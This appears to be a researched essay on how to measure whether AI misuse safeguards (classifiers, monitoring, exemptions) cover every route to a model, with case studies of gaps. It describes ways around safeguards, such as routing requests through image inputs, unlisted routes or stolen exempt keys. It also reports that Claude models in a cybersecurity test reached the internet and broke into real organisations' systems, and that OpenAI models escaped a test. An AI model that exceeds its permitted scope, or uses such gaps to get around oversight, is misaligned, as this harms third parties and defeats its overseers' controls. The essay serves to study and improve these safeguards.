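# Measuring whether AI misuse safeguards cover every API endpoint, cloud platform and zero-retention contract

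## How one model reaches its users, and where safeguards sit

Misuse safeguards are the measures an AI company takes to keep people from using its models for serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, closes abusive accounts and searches stored traffic for signs of misuse. Only the training is part of the model itself, although companies tend to describe all of these measures as properties of the model. The rest are part of the systems that connect the model to its users, which include servers, contracts and staff procedures. A widely sold model has many such systems, and they may not all have the same safeguards.

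Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2, one of its strongest models, in five places. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, a help page current in November 2026, customers can reach it through Anthropic's own apps, its developer platform, and three other companies' cloud services: Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry. Most of these places offer several access routes. An access route, or route, is a particular combination of product, processing mode, data-retention setting, hosting company and account type.

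### A question typed into an app

Suppose a student uses a chat app on her phone to ask how vaccines work. The app sends her question and her account identifier to the company's servers. The servers add the earlier turns of the conversation and the company's standing instructions for the app, then pass the whole text to the model. The model produces its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and the servers forward the tokens to the phone as they come, which is called streaming. The company also saves the conversation, so the student can open it again later.

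She had to open an account before she could ask anything, which gave the company a chance to check her identity. Consumer apps typically check only an email address or a phone number.

When the question arrives, a real-time classifier can score it. This is a separate model that rates a request or an answer while the company is still serving it, and can stop it. The classifiers in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) are themselves language models. They read both input and output and block information that someone would need to build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If the question passes, it reaches the model, which may decline because of its own training. If the model answers, a classifier can score the answer too. For streamed answers, an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy history page has the classifier update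 its score as the tokens appear, so that nobody has to wait for the complete text to be scored. However, the user may already have read the opening lines when the score crosses the threshold.

Offline monitoring is automated or human review of stored traffic after the model has answered. Since no user is waiting, the company can use slower and stronger models. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, scanned the traffic and passed anything suspicious to a larger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Stored traffic also lets reviewers compare requests with one another, which helps when someone splits a dangerous project into fifty questions that each look harmless. Anthropic says it keeps data from its strongest models because some misuse can be detected only across many requests.

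If a classifier or a reviewer finds something, the company can warn the user, restrict the account or close it, which is called account-level enforcement. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) has case studies of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud and biological misuse. The cases show that investigators can catch people after the fact, but not how many they miss, because the report covers only operations that Anthropic found.

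### A developer's program

Instead of the app, software firms mostly use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The firm gets a secret key, and its program sends each request with that key to an endpoint, an address that handles one kind of job. OpenAI's developer documentation lists 28 endpoints, including ones for chat, live speech, file storage and batch jobs, with separate data-retention terms for each. In a batch job, the developer submits a large set of requests at once and collects the answers later. OpenAI can run them whenever it has spare machines, and a filter can work more slowly because no one is reading the answers as they are generated.

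The same safeguards can sit on this path, but one account can now cover many people. The student had her own account, while a bank that builds a help assistant on the API may have a hundred thousand customers behind a single key, and the model company sees the key. It can vet the bank far more closely than it could vet the student, but it knows much less about whoever typed the question. Closing the account to stop one customer's misuse would cut off all the bank's other customers too.

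Business customers can also negotiate over data storage. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API traffic for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and metadata derived from them, such as classifier outputs. Customers who get OpenAI's approval can have zero data retention (ZDR), a setting under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after it has processed a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. Some endpoints, including batch, are not eligible for ZDR, so they may still store content for customers who have it switched on. OpenAI makes customers with ZDR responsible for ensuring that their own users follow OpenAI's policies.

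A classifier may block a vaccine laboratory's ordinary work. The model company can then grant the laboratory an exemption, which is approval for a user or system to reach the model with a safeguard off or relaxed. Under its 2025 procedure, Anthropic manually reviewed whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected its systems.

### The same model through a cloud company

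A firm that already runs its business on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can use the model there. The firm signs in with its cloud account, pays the cloud company's bill and sends requests to the cloud company's address. It may never deal with the model's developer.

When a cloud platform offers a model, the trained refusals still apply because they are part of the model. The other safeguards depend on what the model's developer and the cloud company have agreed and built, including who runs the classifier, who holds the logs, who knows the customer's name and who can shut the account. A setting can even determine whether the model's developer receives the text. According to a developer's blog post from June 2026, *Claude Fable 5's 30-Day Retention*, customers of Amazon's service can use Claude Fable 5 only if they choose a mode that shares prompts and answers with Anthropic. If the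 post is right, this requirement follows from a rule Anthropic introduced that month to keep traffic to its strongest models, including traffic through cloud platforms, for at least 30 days by default.

### What the company has to keep

Contracts about storage matter to safety because the safeguards differ in what they need.

| Safeguard | When it acts | Does it need stored prompts and answers? |
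|---|---|---|
| Checks on the customer | Before access, and at later reviews | No. It needs identity and business records |
| Trained refusals | While the model writes | No |
| Real-time classifiers | Before and during the answer | No. The text has to be in memory only while the request runs |
| Account-level enforcement | After a flag or a report | Partly. A count of flags can be enough to act on, but an investigator needs the text to tell a chemist from a poisoner |
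| Offline monitoring | After the answer | Yes |

A ZDR contract can leave the filters in place. Anthropic has offered some customers a temporary ZDR option on its Fable models and states that real-time classifiers and its enforcement systems still apply to all of their traffic. The provider does lose the ability to review traffic afterwards, which matters most when the customer is also exempt from the classifiers. No classifier blocks an exempt customer's answers, and Anthropic's 2025 case for exemptions relied in part on ongoing monitoring of what such customers did. Without stored text, the remaining safeguards are mostly the model's own refusals and the initial vetting of the customer.

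### A layered claim from May 2025

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Anthropic's May 2025 report is close to one, and it is the best-documented early attempt to base such an argument on several layers of safeguards. Its background is the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that tied growing model capabilities to required protections. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, explains that these protections were called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Level 3 required Anthropic to make its models robust against persistent attempts to misuse them for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

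Anthropic took this to require finding the most likely paths to harm and putting significant obstacles in them, but not blocking every path. It had in mind a person with basic scientific training who would need the model's help with dozens of questions over weeks or months. That person would need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field and still yields good answers. To guard against this, Anthropic used trained refusals, real-time classifiers on input and output, offline monitoring and vetted exemptions. It also offered a bug bounty of up to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, had outside firms watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked keys, and set up a procedure for retraining the classifiers quickly.

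Substantial evidence for the classifiers came from a public challenge in which Anthropic asked attackers to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight, and each took an estimated 33 hours or more. But the challenge used earlier versions of the classifiers. Anthropic acknowledged that the ones it deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer innocent requests, and might therefore be weaker.

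Automated tests of the release candidate partly filled that gap. Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 examples, and the classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. They also blocked 98.3% of a set of successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the older system that had withstood thousands of hours of attack. These figures are adequate for comparing classifiers, but automated replays of known attacks are an easier test than people inventing new ones.

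Anthropic also ran a trial in which 24 novices, in three groups of eight, planned how to obtain an infectious virus. The group with a jailbroken but safeguarded model did no better than the group with only internet search, while the group with an unrestricted model did significantly better. Because the groups were so small, the first result is weak evidence that the jailbroken model gave no advantage. The trial also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against generalising from it.

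All of this concerns how hard a classifier is to beat where it is running, but the standard covered more than that. Its criterion for red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses) called for a demonstration that attackers could not consistently get dangerous help from "any generally accessible systems". As evidence for this criterion, Anthropic cited the challenge on the earlier classifiers and the tests of the release candidate in an appendix. Neither is broken down by app, API endpoint or cloud platform.

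Outside testing also focused on how strong the classifiers were. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how the US and UK government AI testing institutes evaluated several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before release. That work is valuable, but it doesn't show which requests pass through the classifiers once the model is on sale.

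Testing one configuration in depth makes sense because expert attack takes so much time. In an earlier exercise, 405 attackers invited by Anthropic spent an estimated 3,000-plus hours on an early version of its classifier. No company will repeat that for every endpoint, and it shouldn't have to if it can show that the same classifier runs on all of them with the same settings. At the end of its 2025 report, Anthropic committed to keeping an inventory of its deployed models across products and other points of access, and to continuing to test whether the safeguards performed consistently across them. It published no results from either. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models in a partner's environment would meet the standard. Anthropic wrote that it had done so internally but would not share the document because it was confidential. In May 2025, outside readers therefore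 had detailed figures on how strong the filter was, but had to rely on Anthropic's word about where it ran.

The word was wrong in at least one place. From that same month until April 2026, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Claude and rate its answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In a footnote to its 2025 reasoning, Anthropic treated any period when the output classifiers were down and harmful questions got answers as worse than a jailbreak in circulation. It estimated that a highly effective public jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. It expected periods without working classifiers to be rare, but on a route with no classifier they are continuous.

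The arrangement of May 2025 has since been replaced by later models and rules. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and has since published Risk Reports, due every three to six months, that assess its safeguards together with its models' capabilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, is no longer built around AI Safety Levels. In it, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that people will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe through "usage of product surfaces" or through stolen models. Anthropic itself promises to maintain or improve the level 3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. That promise concerns how hard the classifiers are to beat, so Anthropic could keep it even if they did not cover every route to its models.

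## What safeguard coverage means and how to compute it

A safeguard's coverage is the share of requests to a model for which the safeguard ran, its verdict could take effect, and the system recorded the verdict. A request that fails any of these tests counts as uncovered, even if it was harmless or the model declined to answer it.

A safeguard has run on a request only if it has read the content. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of classifiers that screen prompts before a chatbot answers them, tested plainly written harmful requests sent through an input channel that text-only classifiers cannot read. Two such classifiers blocked none of 100. They failed because they never saw the requests, not because they misjudged them. They also blocked none of 100 ordinary innocent requests and none of 100 innocent ones chosen to be hard to judge, where one would expect a working classifier to make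 a few mistakes. A provider that lets customers upload pictures of text but screens only typed text has the same gap, and its logs may still show a classifier running every time.

What counts as a verdict taking effect depends on the safeguard. A real-time classifier must be able to stop or change the answer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Anthropic would start informing people when it rejected or downgraded their requests over national security concerns, so a verdict there can lead to a weaker answer as well as a refusal. With offline monitoring, a flag has to reach a person or program that can act on the account, so a monitor whose flags nobody follows up has zero coverage, however much traffic it reads. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that it had de-emphasised offline monitoring because it hadn't found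 it actionable enough to prioritise.

Coverage requires a record of each check because, without records, a company cannot tell whether a classifier is broken or found nothing to block. The Next Web reported that on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the flag that switched off blocking also switched off logging. The record can omit the prompt and include only the time, the route, the classifier's version, its score and the action taken. Requests from ZDR customers can therefore meet this condition if their contracts let the provider keep such a record.

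When the classifier is down, requests that the model still answers count as uncovered. Requests that fail with an error should be left out of the calculation, because the user gets no help from the model.

The definition also requires a company to choose one safeguard at a time, which takes some care when several work in sequence. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper that reviews how large AI companies screen traffic, Anthropic runs a simple test called a linear probe on all Claude traffic. The probe checks the model's internal activations and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers. In total, this uses roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. If the company names the stronger classifiers as the safeguard, coverage is tiny because they check only the small fraction of traffic that the probe flags, while coverage of the whole sequence could be 100%. The whole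 sequence is the better unit, because a request the probe lets through has still been checked. If the probe was wrong to let it through, that counts as an error on a covered request.

### How coverage differs from recall and robustness

That kind of mistake lowers recall, the share of harmful requests that a classifier catches when it runs. Robustness is how hard the classifier is to defeat deliberately. Neither measures how often the classifier runs. The share of harmful requests that a company stops is the share its classifier covers multiplied by the classifier's recall on those requests. If a classifier with the 99.7% block rate from Anthropic's 2025 tests ran on 90% of harmful requests, it would stop 89.7% of all harmful requests. Perfect recall would raise that to 90%, while running the classifier everywhere would raise it to 99.7%.

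Most of the published evidence is about robustness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example, describes an automated system for attacking the company's biological weapons classifiers. The system tried eight questions against each of three generations of classifiers, and in all 24 combinations it matched or beat the best attack that people had submitted to the bug bounties. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties. The system is useful for finding weak classifiers, and its speed is a reason to be cautious about old estimates of how long an attack takes, but it doesn't measure coverage. The bug bounty doesn't measure coverage either, because Anthropic's approved hackers attack a separate version of the model that no customer uses.

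Other people use the word "coverage" differently. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of security tools for the Model Context Protocol (a standard way to connect models to outside software), defines coverage as the percentage of attack types in a layer of the system that a tool can reasonably detect, block or constrain. ToolHive, for example, has 100% coverage of the layer where software is registered, whether or not anyone has installed it. Anthropic likewise uses "jailbreak coverage" for whether its classifiers deal with all the relevant dangerous subjects. Both uses describe what a safeguard could catch, so they are closer to recall.

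The model may refuse a harmful request even when no safeguard covers it. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, the model behind the blind classifiers refused most of the harmful requests, and only 3% and 6% of attacks succeeded in the two undefended conditions. But these refusals shouldn't be relied on to stop a deliberate attacker. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that many publicly known jailbreaks get around the refusals of most models that have no classifiers in front of them. Classifier coverage should therefore be calculated without counting the model's own refusals.

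### Five routes and their traffic

To calculate coverage over several routes, a company needs each route's share of traffic, w_r, and the share of that route's requests that the safeguard covers, e_r. It multiplies the two for every route and adds up the results:

C = sum over routes of w_r × e_r

In a hypothetical example, a company sells one model through four routes it knows about and a fifth it has forgotten, perhaps an old test server that still answers requests. The company has a real-time classifier and also does cross-request monitoring, which searches stored traffic for patterns across many requests, sessions or accounts.

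| Route | Share of traffic | Real-time classifier covers | Cross-request monitoring covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Standard API | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| ZDR customers | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Cloud platform | 4.9% | 100% | 100%, if the platform retains data |
| Unlisted route | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| **All traffic** | **100%** | **99.9%** | **89.9%** |
| **Lowest route** | | **0%** | **0%** |

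Real-time coverage is 60 + 25 + 10 + 4.9, or 99.9%. Cross-request monitoring also misses the ZDR customers, because it has no stored data to search, so its coverage is 89.9%. This assumes that the cloud platform retains the data and that the company's monitoring can run on it. If either assumption is wrong, coverage falls to 85%.

The company would calculate higher coverage because it doesn't know about the unlisted route and would divide by only the 99.9% of traffic it can see. It would report 100% real-time coverage and 90.0% cross-request coverage. Missing a route can make a coverage figure too high even when every measurement behind it is correct.

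Weighting by traffic is still useful. If coverage drops from 99.9% to 97% overnight, something has broken, and an engineer can find it by checking each route. The figure also gives some indication of how well safeguards cover casual misuse, by people who try a bad idea in whichever app they already have. But people trying to get around the classifier won't choose routes in proportion to their traffic.

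### Weighting by expected misuse

One way to deal with this is to replace each route's share of traffic with its share of expected misuse. If h_r is the number of harmful requests per thousand on a route, that route's share of misuse, m_r, is w_r × h_r divided by the sum of w_r × h_r over all routes. Misuse-weighted coverage is the sum of m_r × e_r over all routes.

In the invented example, suppose harmful requests make up the same share of traffic on each of the four listed routes and a hundred times that share on the unlisted one, because people who know about it tend to have a reason for using it. The unlisted route then has 0.1% of the traffic but 9.1% of the misuse, so real-time coverage is 90.9% instead of 99.9%. If harmful requests are a thousand times as common there, coverage is 50%.

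The weights can also raise a company's coverage figure. ZDR customers usually go through an approval process, so they may misuse the model less often. If they misuse it a fifth as often as everybody else, and there is no extra misuse on the unlisted route, cross-request coverage rises from 89.9% to 97.7%. A company could use this to argue that its ZDR contracts leave a smaller gap than their 10% share of traffic suggests.

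The weights are hard to measure, and the errors mostly make coverage look better than it is. Companies learn about misuse from their safeguards, so they find most of it where the safeguards work best. Offline monitoring will never find misuse among ZDR customers, even if it exists. A route with no classifier and no logs will have no recorded misuse, so a company that relied on recorded misuse would give it a weight of zero and leave the worst route out of the calculation.

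Flags from real-time classifiers help a little, because they can run on ZDR traffic. For the rest, a company has to judge how easily someone can open an account on each route, how anonymous they would be and what they could do once inside. These judgements will be rough, so it makes sense to publish coverage for several sets of weights. If coverage stays above 95% for all the plausible ones, the choice between them doesn't matter much. In the example, coverage ranges from 50% to 99.9% depending on a guess about a route that the company doesn't know it has.

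### The route an attacker would choose

Misuse also shifts between routes. If everyone with harmful intentions learned about the unlisted route and could use it, its share of the misuse would approach 100% and coverage weighted by misuse would approach zero. The last measure is therefore the smallest e_r among the routes that a given attacker can reach, which is zero in the example. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, in a passage about protecting the company's systems, describes security as fundamentally about "the strength of the weakest link".

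The result depends on who the attacker is. Someone with a credit card can use the consumer app and probably the API, but can't easily become an approved ZDR customer. If the company found and closed the unlisted route, the minimum for cross-request monitoring would be 100% for that person but still zero for a dishonest employee of a ZDR customer. Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for the US government's secret networks, is not required to have classifiers. Few would-be poisoners can reach it, although Anthropic notes that millions of people hold the necessary security clearance. It seems right to leave Claude Gov out of the minimum for an anonymous novice and include it for an insider.

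The minimum can also hide a problem if a route's coverage is an average over different kinds of request. Suppose a perfectly accurate classifier covers 99% of a route, and an attacker needs answers to 50 harmful questions. If the uncovered 1% is random, the attacker will have to ask each question about a hundred times, leaving nearly 5,000 blocked requests in the logs. If the classifier instead never runs on requests with images, and these make up 1% of the traffic, the attacker can attach an image to each question and get all 50 answers without being flagged. The company should calculate coverage for requests with images separately, and keep dividing its routes like this until the remaining gaps look random.

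The company in the example can accurately say that nearly all of its traffic passes through a classifier, and 99.9% is the right evidence for that. To claim that most of the misuse it expects passes through a classifier, it has to defend its misuse weights. It can't say that a determined person will always meet a classifier, because the minimum coverage is zero. Claims that a model is protected against bioweapon misuse are usually of this last kind, since one capable attacker is enough to cause a catastrophe.

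### Cases that strain the definition

A classifier in **log-only mode** scores requests and records the scores but can't block anything. Engineers use this mode, for example, to see how many innocent requests a new classifier would stop. A log-only classifier has zero coverage as a blocking safeguard, but it may have full coverage as a monitoring safeguard if someone reviews the log and can close accounts. A company that reports only that its classifier "runs on all traffic" leaves it unclear whether the classifier can block requests or only log them.

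**A different threshold on one route** is a harder case. Suppose the invented company's classifier blocks 95% of harmful test questions at its normal threshold, but only 60% on the cloud platform, where the company has loosened the threshold. The classifier still runs there, can act and leaves a record, so by the definition real-time coverage is still 99.9%. Only recall reflects the difference, and coverage would stay the same even if the company loosened the threshold until the classifier blocked almost nothing. The best fix is to make the threshold part of the safeguard's name. Coverage of "the classifier at its normal threshold or stricter" is then 95%, because the cloud platform's 4.9% no longer counts. It also helps to report recall for each route next to its coverage.

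Some monitors read only a sample of traffic. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the company's description of the monitors that watch its own staff's use of Claude, mainly for misbehaviour by the model. They read everything from some common tools but sample other categories at rates of 25%, 5%, 0.2% and 0.02%. If a monitor picks requests at random, coverage equals the sampling rate, so a 5% sample gives 5% coverage. The chance of noticing a long project is higher. Over 50 harmful requests, a 5% sample has a 92% chance of including at least one, compared with about 10% for a 0.2% sample and 1% for a 0.02% sample.

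Seeing one request is enough only if that request is obviously bad. If a reviewer needs to see at least five of the 50 to recognise the project, a 5% sample of requests succeeds only about 10% of the time. Sampling accounts would therefore be better than sampling requests for cross-request monitoring. Reading everything from 5% of accounts gives a 5% chance of catching any particular attacker, but a reviewer who samples that attacker's account sees all 50 requests. Both designs have 5% coverage, so a company that samples should say what it samples as well as how much.

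**A vetted customer with an exemption** is uncovered. It is tempting to leave such customers out, since the company has decided on purpose to let them through. But an exempt account is also a way in for whoever steals its key, and Anthropic lists this among the ways an attacker might get dangerous help. Its exemptions were not negligible in February 2026. One life-sciences company could have up to 10,000, and a few hundred other users had them, in addition to Claude Gov. (Since November 2025 it has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees instead of the whole organisation.)

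It makes sense to count exempt requests as uncovered and report them separately from accidental gaps. If exempt laboratories sent 2% of the invented company's API traffic, they would account for 0.5% of the total. The company would then report 99.4% covered, 0.5% exempt and 0.1% unexplained, assuming it had found the unlisted route. This requires knowing which requests each exemption applies to. OpenAI's approvals for sensitive security work are narrow enough for that. According to its developer page *Cybersecurity checks*, the basic approval applies only to a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product.

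Finally, a company may put **a weaker classifier, or none, on a cheaper model**. In February 2026 Anthropic used its real-time classifiers on Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It did not list them among the baseline protections for the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 and several older models, which it argued were not capable enough to need them. Its evidence included a trial in which people spent two days planning how to acquire a bioweapon. People with an unsafeguarded Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high. The difference supports treating the two models differently, but the increase with Sonnet 4 was not negligible.

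A company should calculate coverage separately for each model, because otherwise it could raise its overall figure by declaring some models too weak to count. It should also list the models it leaves out and explain why.

### Identical or equivalent safeguards

Because routes differ, the question is whether a company should run identical safeguards on all of them or whether equally effective ones are enough.

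The best argument for identical safeguards is that checking them takes little judgement. Anthropic says it regularly sends the same batches of test prompts to its own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's cloud, and checks that each one blocks the same content. If one platform lets through a prompt that the others block, something is wrong. Expensive attack tests on one platform also give evidence about the others, and when someone finds a jailbreak, the same fix can be applied to all of them.

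Some safeguards can't run on some routes, and a safeguard may work better on one route than on another. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that the effectiveness of technical safeguards varies across deployment settings. Account enforcement is an example. OpenAI can suspend a single abusive end user, after human review and warnings, if the developer has attached an identifier to each user. Otherwise, it may have to suspend the developer's whole organisation. A company would probably be slower to enforce the same rule when thousands of innocent people would lose access.

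OpenAI openly uses different safeguards on different routes. Its cybersecurity protections in the API differ from those in Codex, its coding tool. For ordinary API customers, it monitors traffic and may temporarily cut off access when suspicious activity passes a threshold. Zero-data-retention (ZDR) organisations have similar rules, but OpenAI may also block their individual requests, which makes sense because it will have less data to review later. This extra blocking covers only ZDR customers, the reverse of what one would find for cross-request monitoring.

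Whether extra blocking can replace stored logs depends on the attack. If a single request gives the attacker away, blocking it immediately is at least as good as finding it in a log the next day. But if the attacker has split the project into harmless-looking questions, there may be no single request to block, and extra blocking is a poor substitute for logs. A company's claim that the two arrangements are equivalent is therefore of little use unless it specifies which attacks it covers.

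Anthropic initially applied one retention rule to its strongest models on every platform. Since then it has added the temporary ZDR option, and it is introducing a system that can leave the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic says it made these changes because some organisations' privacy or regulatory obligations make it difficult for Anthropic to hold their data. Some customers apparently could not accept identical retention on every route, and other companies' customers may not either.

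The argument for identical safeguards seems stronger for real-time classifiers, since they don't need stored data and any exception is likely to be an oversight or a matter of cost. Where a safeguard can't run, a company should be able to use a substitute if it tests both routes with the same attacks, including slow ones, and compares how much harmful help the attacker gets on each before the company steps in. The substitute should have its own coverage figure. In the invented example, blocking more of the ZDR customers' individual requests would be an improvement, but cross-request monitoring would still cover none of their traffic.

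## Listing every route to the model

A coverage figure is only as accurate as the list of routes it is based on, and a company can lose track of even a very large route. Anthropic promised in May 2025 to keep an inventory, but its contractor platforms had no blocking classifiers for biological misuse from that month until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August.

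### Eleven months on the contractor platforms

AI companies pay people to chat with their models and score the answers, then use the scores in training. Anthropic gets many of these workers through outside vendors. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access during the gap, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations, not just score a fixed set of answers. The vendors vetted the workers, and Anthropic wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker it plans for. It added in a footnote that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job with a vendor, and a red-teaming job would have been enough to get access.

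The cause was a flag, a setting sent with a request that controls how the servers handle it. Anthropic had meant this flag for internal use only. It turned off logging as well as blocking, so nothing reached a reviewer.

The gap was about nine months old when Anthropic published its previous assessment, the February *Risk Report* (2026). The report described Anthropic's real-time classifiers and its manual vetting of users exempt from them, but in practice some 50,000 people the company had not vetted were exempt. Anthropic wrote that it had considered all its models, including those it ran only internally, and an appendix lists every Claude model by release date. But a list of models doesn't show the different ways of reaching each one. In August the company acknowledged that the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its estimate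 of the February risk.

### Searching the transcripts afterwards

Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them. It prompted Claude Sonnet 5 to flag harmful biological content in every message a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026) gives the same counts and reports that all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

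Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because the conversations were mostly short. It reasoned, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), that serious help with a bioweapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. The search is decent evidence that nobody was openly using the platforms to build a weapon, but it is weaker evidence against someone trying not to stand out.

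The red-teaming transcripts are the biggest problem. Anthropic had named a red-teaming job as a way to get access to the model, but staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts from that work, about 8%. If five of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all five about two times in three. A reader might not have recognised them anyway, because a good red-teaming transcript looks like misuse. It would have helped to read all 378, which is much less work than searching 133 million exchanges, and to check each against what the contractor had been assigned to try.

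The length of conversations also offers little reassurance, because a person could spread weeks of questions over many short ones. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, or roughly eight a day for eleven months. Some must have had far fewer, but many had enough exchanges to do this. Sorting the transcripts by person would test for it directly.

If Sonnet 5 read only the human turns, it could also miss an innocent-looking question that got a dangerous answer. Anthropic could estimate its recall by hiding known harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many Sonnet 5 flagged. Without that estimate, it's hard to know how reassuring it is that 62 transcripts contained nothing clearly bad.

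A second failure on the same kind of platform became known in April 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key, which they used to reach models outside their assigned work. This route was open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, with no biological classifiers blocking requests. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The contractors did not get model weights or customer data, and thezvi adds that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low.

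Anthropic wrote that finding the classifier gap meant an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That seems right, and it probably also applies to other companies. The Next Web points out that no rival has published anything comparable about its safeguards, so there is no way to tell whether Anthropic is more careless than its rivals or just more open.

### What to record about each route

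Security teams have long kept inventories. The Center for Internet Security, a non-profit whose list of controls many firms follow, puts an inventory of devices first and an inventory of software second. A team can't patch or monitor a machine it doesn't know about, and the same is true of a route to the model.

An inventory of routes needs one row for each. The table shows two rows from an invented company, turned on their side.

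| Field | A customer's route | A contractor's route |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model A, release 3 | Model A, release 3, and an unreleased candidate |
| Endpoint | Chat | Chat, through a rating platform |
| Processing mode | Streaming | Streaming |
| Retention setting | 30 days | Until the project ends |
| Host | The company's own servers | The company's own servers, with the platform run by a vendor |
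| Account type | Business customer, vetted by the company | Vendor's staff, vetted by the vendor |
| Safeguards on | Biological classifier (blocking), cross-request monitoring | Biological classifier (log-only) |
| Exemptions | None | Red-team project 14, approved until 30 June |
| Owner | Head of the API product | Head of data collection |
| Last verified | 3 June | Never |

The **model version** field should identify both the product's name and its weights. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to ai.rud.is, but Fable 5 comes with broader blocking classifiers. The name is needed to keep these two routes separate, since their protection differs, and the weights are needed to show that a jailbreak of one may work on the other.

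The **Safeguards on** entry should give the classifier's version, its threshold and whether it can block, separately for each route. Anthropic has a defence that rewrites some of Fable 5's working notes so that competitors can't easily train a model on them. For a few days after launch, a bug limited how well this defence worked on one deployment surface. A company that recorded its safeguards only once per model would have nowhere to note that difference between routes.

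Exemptions should have a name, a reason and an end date. The flag on the contractor platforms in effect exempted 50,000 contractors, but apparently nobody had decided to exempt them. If every exemption needs an entry, a program can detect a bypass without one as an error.

**Owner** means someone with the authority to close the route. **Last verified** should be the date someone last measured the safeguard working, not the date the owner last said it was on, because settings can be wrong for a long time. Anthropic found that filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of its training data had been misconfigured for several model generations without anyone noticing, thezvi reports. "Never" is a valid entry, and probably the most useful one to search for.

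The contractor case suggests that the list should also record who vetted the people using each route, separately from who holds the contract, and whether those people can write their own prompts. Someone who can only choose between two prepared answers poses little threat, even with every classifier off.

Four models, six endpoints, three processing modes, two retention settings, four hosts and three account types make 1,728 possible combinations, though most will not exist. A company can shorten the list by grouping combinations that have the same safeguards with the same settings. But it shouldn't drop a combination only because nobody has used it lately, since an attacker can use a route that has no other traffic.

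### Routes that no customer uses

Several groups, including contractors and evaluation partners, can use a model without buying access. **Evaluation partners** are outside organisations that test what a model can do, often before its release. They usually need the classifiers off, because the test would otherwise partly measure the classifiers. This exemption is deliberate, so safety depends on where the partner runs the model.

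Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests, run with a partner, Irregular, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of text. Claude's prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew. In six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic later reviewed, Claude reached the internet and got into the real systems of three organisations. The models had their ordinary safety training but not the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses for customers. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what they did.

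The earliest of these incidents was in April 2026. Anthropic started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Rep. Casar complained that the April incident had gone unnoticed for roughly three months and that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. Anthropic describes its review as proactive, and it did find the incidents before the two victims it could reach had noticed them. But another company's accident prompted the review, so the criticism seems fair.

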